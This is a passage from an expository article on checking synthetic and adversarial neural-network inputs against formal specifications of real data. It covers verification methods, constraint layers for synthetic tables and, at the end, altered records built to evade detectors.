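# Checking synthetic and adversarial neural-network inputs against formal specifications of real data

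## What it means for an input to satisfy a specification of real data

Formal methods are techniques from logic and mathematics for proving that a computer system behaves correctly. They start from a formal specification, a precise condition that the system should meet. Verification is the attempt to prove that the system meets this condition in every case, or to find a counterexample, a case where it fails. Engineers use these techniques on processors, device drivers and flight software. More recently, researchers have applied them to neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on numbers that a training algorithm fitted to examples.

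Some inputs to a neural network are not genuine. A generator, a model or program that usually works from random numbers, can produce synthetic patient records, network traffic or photographs. An attacker can create an adversarial example by deliberately altering a genuine input so that a model gets it wrong. Using formal methods to tell such inputs from genuine ones, or to guarantee that a generator makes only inputs that conform, requires a specification of real data, which is a precise condition, written by a person or learned by an algorithm, that genuine inputs should satisfy.

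### A false record that passes

Take a hospital record with three dates, counted in days: birth b, admission a and discharge d. A sensible specification is

S(b, a, d): b ≤ a ≤ d

A record with admission on 12 March and discharge on 9 March of the same year violates a specification that requires these dates to be in order. It is therefore a counterexample to the claim that every record in the file satisfies the specification.

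Suppose a fraudster invents a patient who was born on 3 May 1961, admitted on 12 March 2024 and discharged three days later. The record is valid, meaning that it satisfies the specification in use, because its dates are in order. It is also realistic, meaning that the real source of the data could plausibly have produced it. The record is still false, and no rule about dates would catch it. If the fraudster had put the birth in 1790, the record would be valid but not realistic, because no hospital could have produced it in 2024. Adding an upper limit on age to the specification would catch that record.

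### Three tasks

The simplest thing to do with a specification is to check one given input x, that is, to find out whether

S(x)

is true. For the hospital record this takes two comparisons. Whole data sets need more machinery, because a property can involve many rows at once. López, Labonne and Poletti (2021), in *Toward Formal Data Set Verification for Building Effective Machine Learning Models*, used an SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a logical and arithmetic formula or proves that none exist. They turned the data set into one formula and its specification into another, and the solver decided whether both can be true together. Their toy data set has ten rows. The property "at least 100 rows" fails, since no number is both equal to 10 and at least 100.

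Another property in the same work is that the data cover the whole input space, meaning that no point lies further than 1 from every row. The point (2, 2) is a counterexample, but all the values in the toy set lie between −1 and 1, and the specification does not state the limits of the input space. López and colleagues fix this by adding the limits. They note that their method assumes a well-stated specification, which the solver cannot supply.

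Proving something about a generator G is harder, because the proof has to cover outputs that nobody has seen yet:

for all z in Z: S(G(z))

Here z stands for the generator's inputs, and Z is its latent space, the set of all such inputs, which is usually much smaller than the space of outputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task of this kind from the annual contest between verification tools. A generator produces camera images of a vehicle on the road ahead from only five numbers: the desired distance to the vehicle and four random numbers that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The tools have to prove that, for small ranges of the five numbers, the estimate stays within a slightly wider range around the desired distance. This is a guarantee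 about a generator, but S constrains only the second network's distance estimate, so a grey smear that led to the right estimate would satisfy it. The second network also outputs a real-or-fake score, but the specification puts no condition on it.

The third task concerns a network f that receives the data. The aim is to prove that it behaves correctly on every input that conforms:

for all x: S(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

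If f estimates the cost of a hospital stay, for example, Q could be the condition that the estimate is never negative. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) defines the whole verification problem with essentially this formula. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) uses a slightly more general one, F(x, f(x)) ≤ 0 for all x in a chosen set, so that the condition can relate outputs to inputs. In one of its examples, a network predicts the next state of a damped pendulum, and the predicted state must never have more energy than the current one.

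S is the conclusion of the generator proof but an unchecked assumption in the network proof.

### How a solver and interval bounds settle the formulas

Testing cannot prove a statement about infinitely many inputs, so verifiers negate the statement and search for a violation. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes the usual way to do this with an SMT solver, which is to encode the allowed inputs, the arithmetic of every network layer, and the negation of the desired property as constraints. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, they form a counterexample. If it proves that no such values exist, the property holds.

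A toy generator takes a single random number z between 0 and 1 and puts admission on day a = 100 + 10z of the year and discharge on day d = 102 + 9z. The solver receives these equations, the range of z, and the negated specification d < a. Substituting gives 102 + 9z < 100 + 10z, or z > 2, which contradicts z ≤ 1, so every record this generator can produce has its dates in order. If the 102 were 100.5, the same steps would give z > 0.5, and the solver could return z = 0.8, with admission on day 108 and discharge on day 107.7.

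Real networks are harder because their neurons are not linear. The most common kind outputs max(0, v), where v is a weighted sum of its inputs. Each such neuron either passes v on or outputs zero, so in the worst case the solver has to try all 2ⁿ combinations for a network of n neurons. Urban and Miné report that Reluplex, an early solver built for this problem, needed several hours on small networks for aircraft collision avoidance (300 neurons each), and more than two days in one case. The 2026 contest included the same family of problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per property.

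Interval bounds take less computation than solving equations. The verifier carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network, layer by layer. For the toy generator, this gives a between 100 and 110 and d between 102 and 111. The ranges overlap, so the method cannot exclude admission on day 110 with discharge on day 102. This is a false alarm, because that combination would need z = 1 and z = 0 at the same time, but the intervals don't record that both dates depend on z. One fix is to split the range of z into pieces and bound each piece separately. With ten equal pieces, the proof succeeds. In the last piece, for instance, a is at most 110 and d is at least 110.1. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 contest, combines this kind of splitting with tighter bounds that are linear in the inputs.

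Both methods should be sound, meaning that they never report a property as proved when it is false. A sound verifier can still raise a false alarm when it fails to find a proof. Rounding can break soundness. Urban and Miné point out that verifiers for neural networks are typically sound for exact real numbers, whereas computers run the networks in rounded arithmetic. Partly for this reason, *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) redesigned the standard language for verification queries so that the writer can state which kind of number the proof is about. The 2026 contest reruns the network on each reported counterexample, and a tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gains 10 for a right one.

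The tools search for solutions, so the query has to describe a violation of the property. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) therefore defines the problem with an "unsafe" output condition, and the tool returns yes when no allowed input leads to an unsafe output. Someone who forgets to negate the property when writing the query can get a valid proof of the wrong statement.

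### Coverage, strictness and opposite errors

Suppose the verifier is sound and the query is right. How good is S itself? Two quantities describe it. Coverage is the share of genuine inputs that satisfy the specification, and strictness is the share of non-genuine inputs that it rejects:

coverage = P(S(x) is true | x is genuine)

strictness = P(S(x) is false | x is not genuine)

Even the hospital rule can have coverage below 100%. If the hospital opens a newborn's record on the day it admits the mother, and the birth comes a day later, then b > a and a genuine record fails the rule.

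A figure for strictness means little unless we know who made the false inputs and what they knew about the rule. If someone draws the three dates independently and at random from the same long period, the dates fall in the right order about one time in six, so the rule rejects about five sixths of such records. Against a fraudster who knows the rule and orders the dates accordingly, its strictness is zero.

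Different uses of a specification can tolerate different errors. Let R be the set of all real inputs, including future ones, and S the set of inputs that satisfy the specification. A proof about a network shows that it is safe on every input in S. This guarantees safety on every real input only if R ⊆ S, meaning that the specification excludes no real input. Unreal inputs in S don't make the conclusion false, but they make it harder to prove, because the verifier may find a counterexample that will never occur. For example, if a model of road traffic lets other drivers do anything, some driver can always cause a crash, so no self-driving car can pass verification.

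Certifying that an input is real requires the reverse inclusion, S ⊆ R, because otherwise some unreal input would also pass the check. The same inclusion is needed to conclude that a generator's outputs are realistic from a proof that they all lie in S. A failed check proves that an input is fake only if R ⊆ S. Only a specification with S = R would serve every purpose, and for most data nobody can write one.

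Programmers who write test-input generators for ordinary software know this pair of errors well. *We've Got You Covered* (LaFontaine, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) contrasts formal descriptions that cover a superset of what a generator can output with those that cover a subset. Its example is a program that returns either the list [0] or the list [2]. "Lists holding one integer from 0 to 2" is correct as a superset but wrong as a subset, because the program never returns [1].

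The generator proof above is a superset claim, and this leaves a large gap. A program that prints the same invented patient forever satisfies it perfectly. Zhou and Mishra (2023), in *Polymorphic Coverage Types*, developed a way of checking the missing half, that a generator is able to produce every acceptable input:

for all x: S(x) ⇒ there is a z with G(z) = x

This would rule out the one-patient program, though it still leaves open how often each record appears.

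When people need to know that an input is genuine, they often check where it came from instead of examining its content. A camera can hold a secret key and sign each image as it takes it. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the camera signed exactly those bytes. Ordinary editing breaks the signature, but a cryptographic proof can show that a published image was made from a signed original using only permitted edits, such as cropping, without revealing the original. These methods prove the input's origin, whereas a proof that an input x has some property depends only on x, so two identical records always get the same verdict, even if a clerk typed one and a fraudster the other. Proofs of origin also have gaps. A signed photograph of a screen showing a synthetic image will verify, and a genuine photograph from an old camera has no signature to check.

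### Who vouches for the specification

The proposal to make data an explicit part of the verification problem comes from Wing (2021), in *Trustworthy AI*. The classical form of a verification problem is M ⊨ P: the system M satisfies the property P. When the system depends on its surroundings, engineers add a description E of the environment and prove E, M ⊨ P. For a device driver, E could be a model of the operating system. For a machine-learned model Wing proposes

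D, M ⊨ P

where D makes explicit the assumptions about the data. That includes the available data, which people use to train and test the model, and the unseen data it will meet afterwards. The network proof above has this shape, with S in the role of D. Wing's D can also be a probability distribution or a random process that generates inputs. Nobody wants a property to hold for every conceivable distribution, she argues, since a model only has to work for those that the real world produces. The trouble is saying which those are.

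Wing then asks, "How can we trust the specification of D?" Anyone who describes unseen data has to make assumptions about it, and may well make the same ones that went into building the model. If those assumptions are wrong, both the model and the proof fail. To avoid this circularity, she suggests either validating D by separate means, such as statistical tests, or starting with a specification small enough for a person to check by eye and refining it step by step, changing D, M or P as problems appear.

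If 3,000 genuine records all satisfy S, and they are a random sample from the source that will produce future records, we can say with 95% confidence that coverage is above 99.9%. There is no comparable test for strictness, because nobody can draw a random sample of all the fakes that people might make. A person can check b ≤ a ≤ d by eye, but it is hard to see what they would inspect in a specification of photographs.

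Verified AI, a related research agenda, starts from machine learning practice, where a finite set of labelled examples is often the only specification of correct behaviour. This practice is known as "data as specification". In formal methods, however, a specification has to cover all possible inputs. One proposal for closing this gap is specification mining, in which an algorithm infers the specification from data and other observations.

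The same agenda sets three requirements for a generator of training or test data. A hard constraint defines which inputs are legal, a soft constraint defines how similar the outputs must be to real examples, and a randomness requirement limits how the generator may distribute its outputs. Control improvisation is the theory of algorithms that meet all three. For the hospital, the hard constraint could require the dates to be in order, the soft constraint could require lengths of stay to resemble those on real wards, and the randomness requirement could cap how often any one record appears. The generator proof covers only the hard constraint, which the one-patient program meets even though it exceeds the cap.

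### Why a ball around each test point does not describe real data

In practice most network proofs avoid specifying real data at all. They take a test input x, usually an image, and use a small ball around it:

B(x, ε) = {x′ : no coordinate of x′ differs from that of x by more than ε}

The verifier then proves that the network gives every image in the ball the same, correct label. This is a sensible way to study adversarial examples, since an attacker may change every pixel by an amount too small to notice. Researchers in the field know that the ball is a stand-in for a specification of real data. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that designers would like to understand all the "relevant" balls, but this set has no formal characterization, so people often estimate it by the balls around a test set.

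Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, measured how poor the estimate is. They computed the distance between every two images of the same digit in MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. On a scale where the darkest and lightest pixels differ by 1, even the closest pair for each digit was much further apart than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 contest. So a ball of this size around a genuine 7 contains no other 7 from the collection. They also found that neighbourhoods of the training images covered 0% of the test images.

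This is partly because the distance measures only the largest change in any pixel. Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel turns some pixels at the edge of the stroke from nearly black to nearly white, which raises the distance to almost 1, though a person would hardly see a difference. The ball is also full of images with faint independent noise on every pixel, which no pen and scanner would produce. It therefore excludes nearly all real images and includes many unrealistic ones, so it is unsuitable both for a general safety proof and for a certificate that an input is genuine.

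Larger balls soon include images that the network misclassifies, so they do not solve the problem. Geng and colleagues found counterexamples with three different wrong labels within a distance of 0.2 from one image of a handwritten 1.

The radii in current use are still small. Ladner and colleagues list state-of-the-art classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. At a radius of 2/255, or about 0.008, the best classifier has a certified accuracy of 66.04%, meaning that it labels this share of test images correctly and a verifier has proved that the label holds throughout the ball. At 8/255, the best figure is 35.49%. Another problem in the contest varies images more naturally, by moving a camera in a room instead of adding pixel noise, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

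Geng and colleagues instead propose specifications made of neuron activations, one of which covers 84% of the test images of the digit 1. When an input consists of a few measured quantities, people can often write the conditions directly. For example, the collision-avoidance networks take five numbers that describe the aircraft, and their specifications are ranges of those numbers. A table of patient records is closer to this case than to a photograph, because its columns have names and many of the rules connecting them are already known.

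## Synthetic tables whose generator cannot break the rules

Hospitals and banks use synthetic tables when real records are scarce or too sensitive to share. A generator learns from the real table and produces new rows meant to resemble it. Most generators reproduce single columns fairly well, but they often break simple rules that connect one column to another. Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024), in *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, give the example of a patient whose highest recorded haemoglobin level is lower than the lowest. They trained five generators on six real data sets and counted the synthetic rows that broke at least one known rule. In 16 of the 30 combinations, more than half of the rows broke a rule. On a set of intensive-care records with 31 rules, between 78% and 99.9% of rows did, depending on the generator.

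*TabSCM* (2026) finds the same problem in newer generators, using sanity checks such as whether a pair of coordinates lies in California and whether a person's work experience fits their age. The real training data also failed one of the checks in 2.24% of rows, so a generator that never breaks that rule can't produce some of the rows that real sources do.

### Penalties and guarantees

One way to teach a generator the rules is to penalize it for breaking them. Upreti and Belle (2026), in *Logic Tensor Network-Enhanced Generative Adversarial Network*, do this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of a generator and a second network, the discriminator, that learns to tell the generator's outputs from real data. Each rule becomes a function that scores a row between 0 and 1, and training tries to reduce

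L + λ(1 − Sat)

where L is low when the generator fools the discriminator, Sat is the combined score for the rules, and λ sets how much the rules matter. The generator can accept a worse score on the rules in exchange for a better L, so researchers call such a rule a soft constraint.

A penalty can also act after training. *Harpoon* (Shankar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. Between steps, it nudges the unfinished row in the direction that reduces the penalty. This lets a user add a rule that wasn't considered during training, but doesn't guarantee that the finished row will satisfy it.

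A hard constraint is one that no output can break. Stoian and colleagues enforce hard constraints by adding a final stage to the generator, called the constraint layer, which corrects each row before the generator outputs it.

### How the constraint layer works

The layer accepts rules in the form of linear inequalities:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b ≥ 0 (or > 0)

Here the x's are the columns of the table, and the w's and b are fixed numbers. The rule that birth, admission and discharge come in this order takes two such inequalities. The example in the paper has two columns and two rules:

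x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ > 5

The user puts the columns in an order, here x₁ and then x₂. Before training, the program works backwards through this order and removes one variable at a time, using Fourier–Motzkin elimination. Every inequality that contains x₂ gives either an upper bound on it (x₂ ≤ x₁) or a lower bound (x₂ > 5). A suitable x₂ exists only if each lower bound is below each upper bound, which here means x₁ > 5. This rule doesn't contain x₂, so the program can use it to check x₁ without knowing x₂.

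Suppose the generator now outputs the row (7, 3). The layer goes through the columns in forward order. It leaves x₁ at 7, which is above 5. With x₁ fixed, the bounds on x₂ become numbers, and x₂ must be above 5 and at most 7. The value 3 is too low, so the layer clamps it, which means moving it to the nearest end of the allowed interval. Since 5 itself is not allowed, the layer adds a small amount ε. With ε = 0.1, the row becomes (7, 5.1).

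The row (3, 3) shows why the elimination is necessary. Neither original rule restricts x₁ alone, so a layer without the derived rule would leave x₁ at 3, and no x₂ can be both above 5 and at most 3. With the derived rule, the layer first raises x₁ to 5.1 and then sets x₂ to 5.1.

The proof of the guarantee follows the same steps, by induction on the number of variables. Suppose the values chosen so far satisfy all the rules, original and derived, that mention only those columns. For each pair of a lower and an upper bound on the next column, a derived rule requires the lower bound to be below the upper one. These rules hold by assumption, so the allowed interval contains at least one value. Clamping puts the column's value inside that interval, which satisfies every rule that involves only this column and the earlier ones. The proof requires the set of rules to be finite and free of contradictions.

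This proves the statement from the previous section, "for all z in Z: S(G(z))", without searching for counterexamples. The proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it would also hold for an untrained network. The guarantee is therefore not evidence of how well the generator learned the data.

The layer leaves a row unchanged if it is already valid. When it corrects a row and no rule is strict, no other valid row is at least as close to the original in every column. Several corrections can meet this condition, and the order of the columns determines which one the layer makes. In the example, the layer could have kept x₂ nearer to 3 only by breaking a rule, but with other rules it might be able to correct a row by changing either of two columns. Stoian and colleagues want the columns that the generator has learned best to change least.

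Elimination can require a lot of computation. Ten lower bounds and ten upper bounds on one variable produce 100 derived rules, and in the worst case the number grows exponentially as more variables are eliminated. That did not happen on the six data sets. In 29 of the 30 combinations, the layer added at most 0.03 seconds per 1,000 rows.

### What the layer did for the data

The six data sets describe phishing websites, intensive-care patients, two kinds of credit, defects in steel plates and news articles. Each has between 4 and 31 rules, which came with the data or from the researchers' knowledge of the subject. Three of the generators were GANs. The other two were TVAE, which learns to compress rows and reconstruct them, and GOGGLE, which learns a graph of the relations between columns. With the layer in place, no generator broke a rule in any run.

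Stoian and colleagues also tested whether the layer made the synthetic data more useful. They trained ordinary prediction models on the synthetic rows, tested them on real ones, and scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found. GOGGLE gained the most, rising from 0.344 to 0.409. CTGAN, a GAN made for tables, went from 0.517 to 0.516. Attaching the layer only after training changed no average score by more than 0.005, so most of the benefit came from training the generator with the layer attached.

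A further test measured how well classifiers could tell the synthetic rows from the real ones. Their F1 score ranged from 0.87 to 0.95 without the layer and from 0.87 to 0.93 with it. The layer eliminated the generators' frequent rule violations, but their rows were still almost as easy to recognize, so the classifiers were mostly detecting differences that the rules did not cover.

### Rules with "or"

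Linear inequalities that must all hold describe a convex region, so any point on a straight line between two valid points is also valid. Many ordinary rules describe regions that aren't convex. Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Beyond the convexity assumption*, use a table of house sales with rules such as "if the zip code is between 98006 and 98008, the price is over $225,000". This rule allows a $100,000 house in 98005 and in 98009, but not in 98007, which is halfway between them.

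An if-then rule can be written as an "or": either the zip code is outside the range or the price is high enough. Stoian and Giunchiglia extend the constraint layer to any combination of linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". In their example, x₅ must be at least x₁ and at most x₄, and if it is greater than x₂, it must also be at least x₃. If x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3, x₃ = 6 and x₄ = 9, the allowed values of x₅ form two separate intervals, from 1 to 3 and from 6 to 9. The layer changes a generated value of 4 to 3, the nearest allowed value, and changes 5 to 6.

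When a rule contains an "or", eliminating x₅ still means combining each lower bound with each upper bound, but the result keeps the rule's other alternatives. From "x₅ ≥ x₁" and "x₅ ≤ x₂ or x₅ ≥ x₃", the program derives "x₁ ≤ x₂ or x₅ ≥ x₃". Combining this with "x₅ ≤ x₄" gives "x₁ ≤ x₂ or x₃ ≤ x₄". Some value of x₅ satisfies all three original rules exactly when this condition and x₁ ≤ x₄ both hold. The guarantee then follows by the same induction, and the elimination detects contradictory rules before training.

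Stoian and Giunchiglia tested five generators on five data sets. In 13 of the 25 combinations, more than half of the rows broke a rule, and on the house sales data set, every row from all five generators did. The older layer, which can enforce only the rules without an "or", still left violations in every house sales row from one generator. The new layer removed all violations. It also raised the F1 score of models trained on the synthetic data in 19 of 20 comparisons on the classification data sets, once from 0.039 to 0.253.

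### Throwing bad rows away, or working backwards

An alternative is rejection sampling, which generates rows and discards the invalid ones. It needs no elimination and works for any rule a computer can check. But if a share p of the rows is valid, each accepted row takes 1/p attempts on average. On the house sales, Stoian and Giunchiglia could not obtain 1,000 valid rows in 24 hours. Discarding rows can also distort the data, because some kinds of row fail more often than others. In their tests, discarding lowered the F1 score in 17 of 20 cases, in one case from 0.717 to 0.420.

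Rejecting rows that break the rules does not work when a rule is an equation. If a total must equal the sum of two other columns, a generator that draws all three as continuous numbers will satisfy the equation with probability zero.

A generator that writes a record piece by piece can use a solver to find which pieces remain possible. For whole rows, *JANUS* (Racicot, 2026) proposes choosing the constrained columns first and working backwards. JANUS arranges the columns in a graph that shows which columns influence which. For example, age and education influence income, and income influences whether a bank approves a loan. A decision tree predicts each column from the columns that influence it, and stores which values of those columns accompanied each outcome in the training data. If a user wants only approved loans, JANUS sets the loan to approved, draws an income from those that accompanied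 approvals, and fills in the remaining columns. When one column influences several constrained columns, JANUS keeps only the values compatible with all of them.

Racicot proves that every row JANUS generates satisfies the constraints, provided that compatible values exist. JANUS met every constraint across 523 tests. CTGAN and TVAE, using rejection sampling, also did so on average, but they took roughly nine and four times as long, respectively. They also scored lower on a measure of closeness to the true distribution, at 0.858 and 0.892 compared with 0.939 for JANUS. When Racicot replaced JANUS's backward step with rejection, the quality was the same, but generation was up to 49.6 times slower under tight constraints. With constraints on half of the columns, 94% of attempts failed, and the share of constraints met fell to 0.82.

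The guarantee of JANUS warrants more caution than that of the constraint layer. When Racicot removed one term from the criterion for growing the trees, the share of satisfied constraints dropped to 0.72. The proof sketch never uses that term, so either its assumption about compatible values failed or the program departed from the algorithm in the proof. JANUS also sorts numbers into bins, compares two columns by the centres of their bins, and then draws the final values from anywhere inside the bins. If two bins overlap, the final values could come out in the wrong order, and the proof sketch does not cover this step.

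### Valid hospital stays that last no time

All of these guarantees concern validity. Upreti and Belle (2026) show in *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary* that a constraint layer can make every row valid and, in doing so, destroy the quantity the rule is about.

Their argument starts from the margin, the amount by which a row satisfies an inequality. For the rule that discharge comes after admission, the margin is the length of the stay. Real stays have a characteristic distribution, with many short ones and a few long ones, and a realistic table should reproduce it. Whether a generator can do so depends largely on the resolution ratio:

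R = σₛ / σₘ

Here σₘ is the standard deviation of the margin in the real data, and σₛ is the largest standard deviation among the columns that the rule connects. Anyone can compute R before training.

Suppose a hospital's admissions are spread evenly over ten years, so the dates have a standard deviation of about 1,050 days. If the lengths of stay have a standard deviation of 5 days, R is about 210. A generator whose error on each date is 1% of the date's standard deviation is off by about ten days, so it will often put discharge before admission. The discriminator doesn't correct this because, at the scale of ten years, it can barely distinguish a stay of three days from one of minus three.

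When a record puts the discharge before the admission, the constraint layer corrects it by moving the discharge to the nearest permitted moment, which is the admission itself. Suppose the generator has learned how each date is distributed but not how the two dates are related, and half of its records have them in the wrong order. After clamping, half of the stays have zero length. The other half are mostly far too long, often by years, because the two dates are barely related.

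Upreti and Belle turn this into a bound on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares two distributions by the largest gap between their cumulative shares. It is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when they don't overlap. If a share v of the generator's rows breaks the rule, then

distance ≥ max(v, 1 − v) − (a term that shrinks like 1/R)

The v comes from the clamped stays, because no real stay has zero length. The 1 − v comes from the overlong stays, because almost all real stays end within a few weeks and these do not. The distance therefore cannot fall much below one half when R is large. This holds if the layer is applied to a finished generator that has learned the columns separately. If the layer is present during training, v can approach 1, probably because the clamp corrects the order anyway, so training does not push the generator to get it right.

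Penalties don't solve the problem because they give the generator almost no signal about which way to move. The score for a rule changes noticeably only when a row is close to the boundary, and the share of rows that close is proportional to 1/R. On a set of molecular energies with R in the tens of thousands and above, a generator trained with a penalty satisfied the orderings in 58% of cases, versus 49% for one trained without the rules.

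### A change of coordinates

The remedy is to have the generator produce the margin itself. It outputs an admission date and a free number z, and a fixed formula computes the discharge:

discharge = admission + log(1 + eᶻ)

The logarithm is positive for every z, so every record is valid without correction. For a column with a lower bound l and an upper bound u, the formula is l + (u − l)/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which always lies between them. A column determined by an equation is calculated from the others. The bounds come from the same Fourier–Motzkin elimination as in the constraint layer. Mathematicians call such a coordinate system a chart, which explains the paper's title.

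The formulas can also run in reverse, turning each real record into its own values of z. The discriminator compares real and synthetic records in these coordinates, where the length of stay varies as much as the admission date does. When Upreti and Belle kept the formulas but gave the discriminator the original columns instead, the distance on the molecular energies rose from 0.040 to 0.838.

They compared the method with the constraint layer on the same small GAN, with ten training runs for each data set. Both produced only valid rows. The distances between real and synthetic margins were:

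| Data | Margins | R | Constraint layer | Change of coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alchemy (molecules) | differences between energies | 3×10⁴ to 7×10⁶ | 1.000 | 0.040 |
| tmQM (metal complexes) | difference between energies | 2.3×10⁴ | 1.000 | 0.045 |
| Transition1x (reactions) | energy barriers | about 10³ | 0.999 | 0.065 |
| New York taxis | trip duration; total charge minus fare | 1.1×10³; 3.6 | 0.574 | 0.099 |
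| New York flights | flight duration | 3.0×10³ | 1.000 | 0.086 |

The taxi figure for the constraint layer averages two very different results. For trip duration the distance is 1.000, while for the total charge, which visibly exceeds the fare at the scale of the data, the clamp rarely acts. Upreti and Belle used the flights to test the theory. Before training, they computed R and wrote down their predictions, including what would count as a failure, and all the predictions held.

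The usual quality measures did not detect the collapse. On the metal complexes and the reactions, the constraint layer matched the statistics of individual columns slightly better than the new method did. This makes sense because moving a discharge by a few days hardly changes the distribution of discharge dates over ten years.

Clamping does as well or better when R is small. Of the six data sets that Stoian and colleagues used, only the steel defects have a large R, about 1,800. Changing coordinates there reduced the distance from 0.745 to 0.117. On the other five, changing coordinates for every column made the margins worse, in one case raising the distance from 0.131 to 0.657. One reason is that some real margins take exact values repeatedly. A patient with a single haemoglobin test has the same maximum and minimum, but the formula above can never return a difference of exactly zero.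 Upreti and Belle therefore recommend a hybrid, which changes coordinates only where a briefly trained generator often breaks the rule and the margin varies continuously. The hybrid beat the constraint layer on three of the six data sets, two of them narrowly, and tied on the rest.

Someone with a single rule of this kind can get much of the benefit by hand. In the taxi data, replacing drop-off time with trip duration and requiring the duration to be positive cut the constraint layer's distance for that margin from 1.000 to 0.118.

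The proof for the new method shows that every generated row obeys the rules and that, for any distribution of positive margins, some distribution of z would reproduce it exactly. In experiments, training came close to such a distribution. The method cannot generate rows like the 0.08% of real reactions that break one of the energy rules, and it does not yet handle rules with "or".

### A theorem and its released code

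For their comparison, Upreti and Belle ran the constraint layer from Stoian and colleagues' published code, which they had to repair before it reached the promised 100% validity. One fault was in how the code eliminated variables. Suppose the total charge must equal the fare plus the tip. This rule is written as two linear inequalities, one requiring the total to be at least the sum and the other requiring it to be at most the sum. Combining them to eliminate the total also cancels the fare and the tip. The code kept a stale term for a variable that had cancelled in this way.

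The other fault concerned ε, the small amount that the layer adds when a rule is strict. The code's default was 10⁻¹². The usual 64-bit format can't represent differences below about 10⁻⁷ seconds in a time stored as 1.7 billion seconds, so adding 10⁻¹² changes nothing. The drop-off time then equals the pick-up time, which breaks the strict rule. With this default, the measured validity was 0%.

Neither fault contradicts the theorem, which assumes exact real numbers and a correct elimination. Rounding caused a similar small lapse for Upreti and Belle, leaving 0.1% of the rows invalid in one run of a variant of their own method. One safeguard is to check each finished row against the original rules, which takes only a few additions and comparisons per rule and doesn't rely on the elimination being right.

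### Letting language models find the rules

Someone still has to write the rules, which Afonja, Cüppers and Fritz describe as a costly bottleneck in *From Noisy Oracles to Useful Constraints*. They use large language models as a cheap but unreliable substitute for experts, extracting candidate rules from the models and then verifying and selecting among them.

*Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guan and Liu, 2026) describes a similar loop for three kinds of rule: equations, linear inequalities, and dependencies between categories, such as the state that each zip code belongs to. A language model receives a description of the table, summary statistics and 100 sample rows, and proposes executable rules. A program then tests each rule on the complete table. If more than 0.5% of the rows to which a rule applies break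 it, the model receives up to 20 of the violating rows as counterexamples and may revise the rule up to three times. The process runs three times for each kind of rule, and the model is told to look for new rules each time.

To measure success, Zhao and colleagues hid 30% of the rows in three tables with known rules. They used the hidden rows to build tests that mixed genuine rows with violations of each known rule. The table below compares the share of violations caught by the discovered rules with the share caught by rules from a single prompt without any checking.

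| Kind of rule | Model | Single prompt | With testing and revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 inequalities | GPT-5.6 Luna | 68% | 83% |
| 17 inequalities | Claude Sonnet 5 | 63% | 92% |
| 12 equations | GPT-5.6 Luna | 95% | 100% |
| 12 equations | Claude Sonnet 5 | 92% | 99.6% |
| 13 category dependencies | GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 97% |
| 13 category dependencies | Claude Sonnet 5 | 44% | 96% |

These figures measure strictness only against rows made by breaking a listed rule. The discovered rules can also reject genuine rows. The 0.5% tolerance applies to each rule separately, so the 29 inequalities found on one data set could, in the worst case, together exclude 14.5% of the real rows. The number of inequalities found also varies between runs, ranging from 0 to 17 on the news articles across three random selections of the training rows.

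Zhao and colleagues then used the rules to repair the output of four ordinary generators on seven data sets. Where the system had found equations, 98% to 100% of the rows broke at least one before the repair. Afterwards, no row broke a rule that the system had kept and could repair. The order of repairs matters because changing a row to satisfy one rule can make it break another. On basketball statistics, repairing the inequalities before the equations left some inequalities violated in 24 of 36 tests, while the opposite order left none violated.

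Like clamping, the repair moves a row that breaks an inequality to the nearest valid point, which lies on the boundary. Zhao and colleagues checked the distributions of single columns and how useful the data was for prediction, but Upreti and Belle's results suggest that a collapsed margin could pass the column check.

A rule that fits the whole table can still be wrong. If the oldest patient in a hospital's records is 103, the rule "age at admission is at most 103" fits every record but will reject a genuine patient who is 104. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their system also processes one row at a time, so it can't discover that two patients must not share an identity number. Database researchers write this kind of rule as a denial constraint.

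## Altered records that obey the rules of a database

Records altered to deceive a model are a harder test of a specification than the output of an ordinary generator. Ordinary generators break rules because they have learned them imperfectly, but someone who alters a genuine record to deceive a model has a reason to follow the rules. For example, someone who makes a phishing page, which imitates a well-known site to steal passwords, wants an automatic detector to classify it as harmless. If a filter in front of the detector discards records that break a known rule, the altered record has to satisfy the rules as well as deceive the detector.

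### A row of numbers and a web page

Many phishing detectors take a row of numbers as input instead of the web page itself. A program computes these numbers from the page's address and code. They include the length of the address, the number of digits in it and the share of links that lead to other sites. Researchers call the set of all possible rows the feature space and the set of actual pages the problem space. Anyone can change a number in a row, but an attacker has to publish a page, and many rows don't correspond to any possible page.

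In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) give the example of a row in which 100% of a web page's links are empty and 20% lead to other sites, which they call impossible for a real page. The row also has 0.5 in a column that records whether the page uses a certain function, where only 1 (yes) and 0 (no) make sense.

The 0.5 breaks a structural rule, which limits a single column's type, range or permitted categories. Whoever designed the columns knows these rules. The link shares break a rule about how columns relate to each other. People rarely write down rules of this second kind, so CaFA, a system for testing how easily altered rows cause errors in a neural network, infers them from data, a process called rule mining.

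### Valiant's rules and denial constraints

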